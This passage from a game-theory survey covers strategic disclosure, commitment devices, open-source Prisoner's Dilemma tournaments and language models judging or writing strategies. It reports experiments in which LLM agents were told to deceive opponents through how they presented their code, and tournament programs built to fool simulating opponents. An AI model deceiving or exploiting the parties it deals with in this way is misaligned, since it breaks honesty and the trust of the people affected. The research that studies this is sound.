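Disclosure must also cost nothing. Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, buyers pay 1 per apple, and a label costs 10. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent and the rest use labels. Buyers then expect an average of 10 apples in an unlabelled box, so a seller with 20 apples gets 10 either way. Sellers average 42, but would average 50 if nobody could use labels. Although each seller chooses rationally, 60% of them are worse off than they would be without labels.

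In *Strategic Information Revelation*, Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) extend the question to players who will later play a game with each other. They give sufficient conditions for full disclosure and examples in which it doesn't occur. For one class of such games, *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* proves that an equilibrium with full disclosure exists exactly when the players can present a rich enough range of evidence.

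### When disclosure is a collective-action problem

The sellers who would have preferred that no one used labels were competing for the same buyers. Parson, Zeckhauser and Coglianese (2002), in *Collective Silence and Individual Voice*, study similar conflicts within groups, which they call "information games". They point out that the original prisoners were deciding whether to reveal information. Talking or staying silent is usually little burden in itself, and the payoffs depend on what others do with the information.

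In some information games, the group benefits from silence, as when several firms know about a risk that regulators have not discovered. The structure of the game depends on how outsiders treat those who talk and those who don't:

- If the first few revelations do most of the damage and outsiders punish the last few holdouts, each member prefers silence unless enough others have talked. This is an assurance game, like the stag hunt.
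- If a prosecutor needs only one witness and rewards only the first, a member gains by talking when the others are silent but not when many have talked. This is Chicken.
- If outsiders reward the first to talk and also punish the last holdouts, each member does better by talking whatever the others do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, though Parson and colleagues suspect that the combination is relatively uncommon.

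A group finds it harder to stay silent when its members differ. In 1975, makers of aerosol products jointly denied that CFC propellants harmed the environment. Johnson's Wax then announced that it was giving them up, which was easy because only two of its dozens of aerosol products contained them. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest and financially weakest of the large American tobacco companies, agreed to release secret studies of the harm done by cigarettes. If members who talk early get the best terms, even those who would prefer everyone to stay silent may hurry to talk.

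In these cases, revealing information is equivalent to defection. Concealment is the selfish choice, as in the second dilemma, only if disclosure helps others at the discloser's expense. Parson and colleagues give research as an example. Suppose two firms each start with a payoff of 1, and revealing a discovery lowers a firm's payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 2. The payoffs are then those of the original Prisoner's Dilemma, with revealing in place of cooperating, because each firm can use its rival's discovery without sharing its own. A conditional cooperator's rule gives a concealing partner no such benefit. Parson and colleagues cite patents as society's remedy, since they let inventors publish their work and still profit from it.

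Whistle-blowers also make sacrifices to help others, but their game is often closer to an assurance game, because speaking out is less dangerous when many do it. Organising a group is difficult because the first person to suggest speaking out together is nearly as exposed as someone who has already gone to the authorities.

### Disclosing information on conditions

The two firms could escape their dilemma if each could reveal its discovery only to a rival that was bound to do the same. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) develops a general theory of such arrangements, in which players can also set conditions on how others will use what they learn.

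Their main example concerns two countries close to war over a territory. Country 1 offers to divide it, and Country 2 either accepts or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover the location of a weak point that Country 1 could then attack. The following numbers are invented.

The territory is worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with 70% probability if strong and 30% if weak, so the smallest share it will accept is 0.6 if strong and 0.2 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that Country 2 is strong. Offering 0.2 brings Country 1 an average of 0.65, since a weak opponent accepts and a strong one fights, while offering 0.6 would bring it only 0.4. It therefore offers 0.2 and accepts the risk of war.

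A strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength. But once Country 1 knows the location of the weak point, attacking it gains Country 1 0.1 and costs Country 2 0.2. (Without inspectors, Country 1 wouldn't risk attacking the wrong place.)

| What a strong Country 2 does | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conceals its strength, and they fight | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Admits inspectors without conditions | 0.5 | 0.4 |
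| Admits inspectors in return for a 0.7 share and no attack | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Unravelling fails here because an honest inspection would leave even the strong country worse off than war. Attaching conditions to the inspection leaves both countries better off than they would be if they fought. If Country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it wouldn't need a condition about the attack.

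DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem extends the commitment folk theorem to games of this kind. Each player submits a device that determines what the player reveals and how the player acts, depending on which devices the others have chosen.

1. If everyone has chosen the agreed devices, all the players reveal their private information to each other and carry out the plan they agreed for those facts.
2. If one player has chosen a different device, the others share their information only among themselves and take the actions that hold that player's payoff down the most.

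By the theorem, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could expect under that punishment. They include the payoffs of every efficient outcome that meets this condition.

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that, without verification, the payoffs must also be incentive compatible, which means that no player would gain by misreporting its information. The agreement in the example would not meet this condition if the weak country got only 0.2, because that country could claim to be strong and get 0.7. DiGiovanni and Clifton do not need the condition because their players check the facts.

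The theorem therefore depends on strong assumptions. Players must be able to prove all their private information or reveal none of it, read each other's devices, and bind themselves to what their devices prescribe. They also need a shared source of random numbers, but not a mediator.

The agreed devices recognise only each other, as Howard's MIRROR programs do. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a program that responds to what other programs do, adapted from Oesterheld's program that occasionally cooperates without checking the other program. Theirs also occasionally reveals its information without checking, so a player can gain slightly by exploiting it. If it does this with probability ε, the gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 0.01 and 11% when ε is 0.05.

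This is hard to put into practice because a program's code may contain the information its owner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing the private information separately from the code that makes decisions. Alternatively, copies of two AI agents could inspect each other inside a sealed system that releases only what their devices permit and deletes everything if a copy tries to send more. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that their commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that today's AI systems and human institutions are neither transparent enough nor able to make the necessary commitments.

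Even if the countries had devices that let them prove everything and bind themselves to a peaceful division, they would still have to agree on terms. If Country 2 is strong, any division that gives it between 0.6 and 0.8 would leave both countries better off than war. Country 2 might therefore allow inspection only if it gets 0.78, while Country 1 offers no more than 0.62, and they would then fight.

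## Tournaments played with open strategies

Howard only imagined his tournament, and Danielson wrote the players for his own. In 2013, Alex Mennen held a real tournament on the forum LessWrong, with 21 entries that could read each other's code. Later organisers let programs run their opponents' code, had language models write the programs, or used strategies written in plain English instead of code.

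### Programs that received their opponents' code

Each program in Mennen's tournament played a single Prisoner's Dilemma against every other program, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It received its opponent's code and had ten seconds to choose a move. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. Failing was therefore always worse than defecting. The program with the highest total won half a bitcoin.

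The 21 programs scored an average of 29.4. Each would have scored 40 if all had cooperated and 20 if all had defected. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The last column below gives averages from 100 reruns by a forum member.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
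| Margaret Sy | defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 (1st) | 34.95 (3rd) |
| rpglover64 | defected at random, 50% of the time | 38 (2nd) | 32.03 (7th) |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | defected at random, 50% of the time | 36 (3rd) | 32.48 (6th) |
| selbram | always defected in practice | 34 | 36.15 (2nd) |
| Quinn | cooperated only with constant cooperators | 33 | 37.08 (1st) |
| Three separate entrants | always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | about 26.1 each |

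Much of the original ranking was luck. The three constant cooperators behaved identically, but their scores differed by up to 4 points, and the winner dropped to third in the reruns.

The two programs that did best in the reruns defected against nearly everyone. A constant defector gets 1 point from each opponent and 2 more from each one that cooperates, so selbram's original score of 34 means that seven opponents cooperated. Another forum member examined those opponents and found that all but two would also have cooperated with a plain constant defector. Selbram had meant the program to copy its opponent's move if the opponent simulated it properly, but no opponent passed that check, so it always defected.

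Quinn's program defected against everyone except the three constant cooperators, but its average in the reruns implies that about seven of its other 17 opponents cooperated with it. Some entrants judged an opponent by how it would treat a constant cooperator, and Quinn had hoped to fool them by passing that test. The program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time. The timeout didn't raise Quinn's score, but it lowered the opponent's from 1 to 0. Only the top scorer won a prize, which gave entrants a reason to harm each other that players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma don't have.

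Random programs did well partly because they misled opponents that simulated them. A random program might cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the actual game against an opponent that had relied on the simulation. Other entrants made mistakes. One wrote a variation on PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code in the usual way. Another noticed that their program cooperated with a constant defector and defected against itself, but didn't bother to change it.

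Every program had access to its opponent's code, but few could work out from it what the opponent would do. Many cooperated anyway, so defectors prospered here as they do in a trusting population.

### A tournament with simulation built in

A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, let each program run its opponent without seeing the opponent's code. A program could supply a history of earlier moves and get the opponent's next move. Hiding the code ruled out programs like Howard's MIRROR, which search for a copy of their own text.

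Eleven programs entered. Each match lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out and the rest played again, until one program was left or the leaders tied. The organiser repeated the whole tournament 1,000 times.

Two programs, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, tied for first place, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot came third. In 963 of the 1,000 repetitions, these three reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. All three used simulation to check whether an opponent would punish defection, and cooperated if it would. The program that always defected never survived the first stage.

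DavidMonRoBot's author limited how long it spent simulating other programs, so that opponents simulating it would be less likely to run out of time. But it was also written to defect in the last round against opponents that didn't simulate it. Another program, SimpleTFTseer, looked ahead to that round, found the defection, and defected from the start. DavidMonRoBot lost about 200 points over the match because of a planned defection that would have gained it 2.

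Simulation worked much better in 2014 than code-reading had in 2013, but the programs also played 100 rounds per match instead of one. One version of Tit for Tat, which didn't simulate its opponents, had the second-highest average score. The results therefore don't show how much of the cooperation came from simulation and how much from repeated play.

### Language models that write and read programs

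A reader that understands code in general might avoid some of the failures of 2013. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked large language models to predict, from each program's code alone, whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates.

The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered its accuracy only to 84%, so it wasn't relying on labels such as "Tit for Tat". Asking a model to reason step by step helped a great deal, raising one small model's accuracy from 40% to 80%. As in 2013, programs that acted at random were harder to predict.

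A conditional cooperator's choice depends on how the other program will treat it, but the test covers only how that program treats a constant cooperator. Under this test, Quinn's program would have counted as cooperative.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received the other's code and played ten rounds of a game. The models then saw the code and results, wrote new programs, and played again, for ten matches in all. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of three kinds of agent:

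- **Payoff maximisers** were told only to maximise their own score.
- **Cooperative maximisers** were also told not to deceive or exploit their opponents.
- **Deceptive maximisers** were told to mislead opponents where it helped, including through the way they presented their code.

The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coloured coins, and taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points.

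Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly, but they didn't score much more than their opponents. In general, deceptive, cooperative and payoff-maximising agents all scored best against cooperative agents, who lost a little to the other two kinds. In evolutionary simulations based on these scores, payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while either a cooperative or a deceptive population could be stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

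The programs used their opponent's code most in the first match, and much less afterwards. The models that wrote the programs still responded to the opponent's previous program, ignoring it in only 9.9% of later matches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple programs similar to Tit for Tat, which respond to the opponent's moves instead of its code. Repetition may therefore explain much of the cooperation here too.

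### Strategies written in plain language

If a language model is going to interpret a program anyway, the players could describe their strategies in words. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested this with nine short documents, the longest only a few paragraphs. (Glass credits the 2013 tournament to Benja Fallenstein, but Mennen ran it.)

In each round, one player is the "dictator" and alone decides whether to share 60 units equally with the recipient or take them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient. Each of the nine strategies acts as dictator towards all nine, including a copy of itself, which makes 81 decisions.

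Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, with 30 units worth 3.43 points and 60 worth 4.11. Any two strategies meet twice, once in each role, and the two rounds together form a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player scores 7.55 points by taking while the other shares, 6.87 if both share, 4.11 if both take, and 3.43 by sharing while the other takes.

The nine strategies had the following rules.

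| Strategy | When it shares as dictator |
|---|---|
| Generous | always |
| Selfish | never |
| Intelligence | if the recipient's decisions depend in a non-trivial way on whom it meets |
| Anti-exploiter | if the recipient seems cooperative or kind |
| Universalizability | if copies of the recipient would share with each other |
| Conditional cooperator (CC) | if the recipient shares with other conditional cooperators but not with players who wouldn't reciprocate |
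| Mirror | if the recipient would share with it |
| Cooperation coalition | if the recipient is cooperative but not generous to selfish players |
| Chivalry | if the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator |

Mirror is the conditional cooperator of the earlier sections and is unrelated to Howard's MIRROR. CC defects against unconditional cooperators, so it behaves more like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

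The next table shows the judge's decisions and the final ranking. The counts include the round each strategy plays against its own copy.

| Strategy | Takes from | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Selfish | 8 | 8 | 59.055 |
| Cooperation coalition | all except Mirror, CC and itself | 3 | 7 | 59.005 |
| Chivalry | Cooperation coalition, CC, Intelligence, Selfish | 5 | 7 | 57.651 |
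| CC | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 7 | 56.298 |
| Anti-exploiter | Selfish | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Universalizability | Selfish | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Intelligence | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 6 | 52.864 |
| Generous | nobody | 9 | 5 | 48.076 |
| Selfish | everybody | 0 | 1 | 40.432 |

Both unconditional strategies finished at the bottom. The top three are also the only strategies that no other entry weakly dominates.

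When Mirror meets its own copy, its rule allows both to share or both to take, as with any two conditional cooperators. The judge chose sharing. In one recorded decision, it compared Mirror to Tit for Tat and saw no reason for such players to take. Glass defends this choice as what Mirror's author probably intended, but accepts that it comes from the judge and not from the strategy. Having one judge decide for both sides also helps, because two players who interpreted their rules separately might resolve the circularity differently, and one would then share while the other took.

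### Why it is costly to be misread

A dictator who shares gives up 0.68 points (4.11 − 3.43), and the recipient gains 3.43. The gain is about 5.07 times the loss, a ratio Glass calls the exchange rate, so receiving one share makes up for giving five.

A strategy loses far more when others misjudge it than when it misjudges them. If Mirror mistakenly shared with Selfish, it would lose 0.68 points and come second. If one other dictator mistook Mirror for a selfish strategy and took from it, Mirror would lose 3.43 points and fall behind Cooperation coalition, Chivalry and CC. An author therefore has good reason to write a document that others will interpret correctly, even if that means sharing a little too often.

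The exchange rate also explains the close result at the top. Cooperation coalition gains 3.38 points on Mirror by giving five fewer shares, but loses 3.43 by receiving one fewer.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. A misread player therefore still loses more than one who cooperates by mistake, but the difference is smaller than in Glass's game.

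### Punishing or protecting unconditional cooperators

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry treat selfish players the same way but treat Generous differently. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous's gifts help selfish players do well. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an innocent, so it takes from anyone who takes from Generous. The two strategies therefore take from each other, and each gets 4.11 points from their meeting instead of 6.87.

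Danielson and Gauthier had a similar dispute about reciprocal cooperators. Philipps describes players on Gauthier's side as defecting against anyone who exploits unconditional cooperators, and Chivalry follows a similar rule. Glass works out when such a rule deters exploitation. A dictator gains 0.68 from each Generous player it exploits and loses 3.43 for each Chivalry player who retaliates, so exploitation benefits it only if there are more than five Generous players for every Chivalry player. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, more than two would be enough.

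Glass also modelled a population in which successful strategies become more common. Under strong selection, it could settle in two ways:

- In about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and CC ended with a third each, and Generous almost disappeared.
- In the other 20%, Mirror made up 30%, Chivalry 19%, and Generous, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability 17% each. Cooperation coalition almost disappeared.

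Average payoffs in the two populations differed by only 0.3%, so the two sides lose far more by fighting than either could gain by winning. The second population is stable only if the exchange rate is above 4. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation would still prevail, but a population that protected Generous would not last.

A further calculation supports Danielson's claim that unconditional cooperators indirectly help exploiters. Glass supposed that a group of authors cared only about everyone's total payoff and all chose the same strategy, while self-interested authors chose the best response for themselves. Generous produced a lower total than every other strategy except Selfish, because it encouraged the self-interested authors to exploit it.

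### How far the judges agreed

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same 81 encounters. Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 and Fable on 78. (Safety filters stopped Fable from judging eight rounds that involved Chivalry, and another Claude model replaced it.) The three disagreed about five decisions, all borderline, such as whether Anti-exploiter counts as too generous to selfish players.

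Even a few disagreements can change the ranking. If Cooperation coalition had shared with Anti-exploiter, Anti-exploiter would have given eight shares and received eight, tying with Mirror for first place instead of coming joint fifth. The finding that conditional strategies beat unconditional ones is much more robust, because Generous and Selfish trail by several points, but it still depends on which nine strategies took part.

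### What happens when players can conceal

The rules of these tournaments made every strategy open, so the results can show what a player gains from having an open strategy, but not whether it would choose to reveal it. The same is true of the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues.

Glass's table gives some idea of what would happen if one strategy could hide its document. The result depends on how the seven conditional strategies would treat a player with a blank page, which their rules don't specify. If they all took from that player, a hidden Selfish player would still score 40.4, since only Generous shares with it even when its document is visible. A hidden Mirror would lose the shares of six other strategies, or 20.6 points, and would finish below Selfish. But if all seven shared with a player whose page was blank, a hidden Selfish player would score 64.5 and win the tournament.

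Entrants in 2013 could conceal their strategies to some extent by writing code that was hard to follow. One of them, itaibn, disguised a program that acted at random. It scored 34 in the original tournament but averaged 28.4 in the reruns, less than the three undisguised random programs. This is weak evidence against concealment, because the disguised program may also have chosen its moves differently from the others.

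Experiments with people have tested the choice more directly, though participants could reveal only their past behaviour or identity, not a binding rule. In *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, Kamei had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with randomly chosen partners. They could build a reputation under their own identities, but a substantial minority hid them. In another experiment, reported in *Information Disclosure and Cooperation in a Finitely-repeated Dilemma*, Kamei found that cooperation failed to develop under random matching because many people didn't reveal their past behaviour.

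In *Voluntary Disclosure of Information and Cooperation in Simultaneous-Move Economic Interactions*, Kamei (2020) used a game in which two players choose at the same time how much to contribute to a common fund. Players who disclosed their past behaviour earned more when they met others who had disclosed, but under random matching they risked exploitation by those who hadn't. Cooperation stayed high when disclosure was compulsory or when Kamei matched players by whether they had disclosed.

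A player who discloses a generous record and then stays generous to everyone shows defectors whom to exploit. A strict conditional cooperator wouldn't face that risk.

Kirchsteiger and colleagues (2024) obtained a more favourable result with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which strangers moved one after the other. Before deciding whether to risk cooperating, the first player could sometimes learn what the second had done in earlier games. Disclosure increased cooperation, and it worked as well when it was voluntary as when it was compulsory. Second players with good records chose to disclose them. Kirchsteiger and colleagues suggest that these players expected silence to suggest uncooperativeness, just as leaving a box unlabelled counts against Grossman's seller.

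The order of moves may explain why voluntary disclosure worked better here. The second player sees the first player's move before responding, so disclosing a good record can win the first player's cooperation without exposing the second player to exploitation. In Kamei's simultaneous game, a player who discloses has to contribute without knowing what the other will do. The first player in the sequential game still takes a risk, because a record of past cooperation doesn't oblige the second player to cooperate again.
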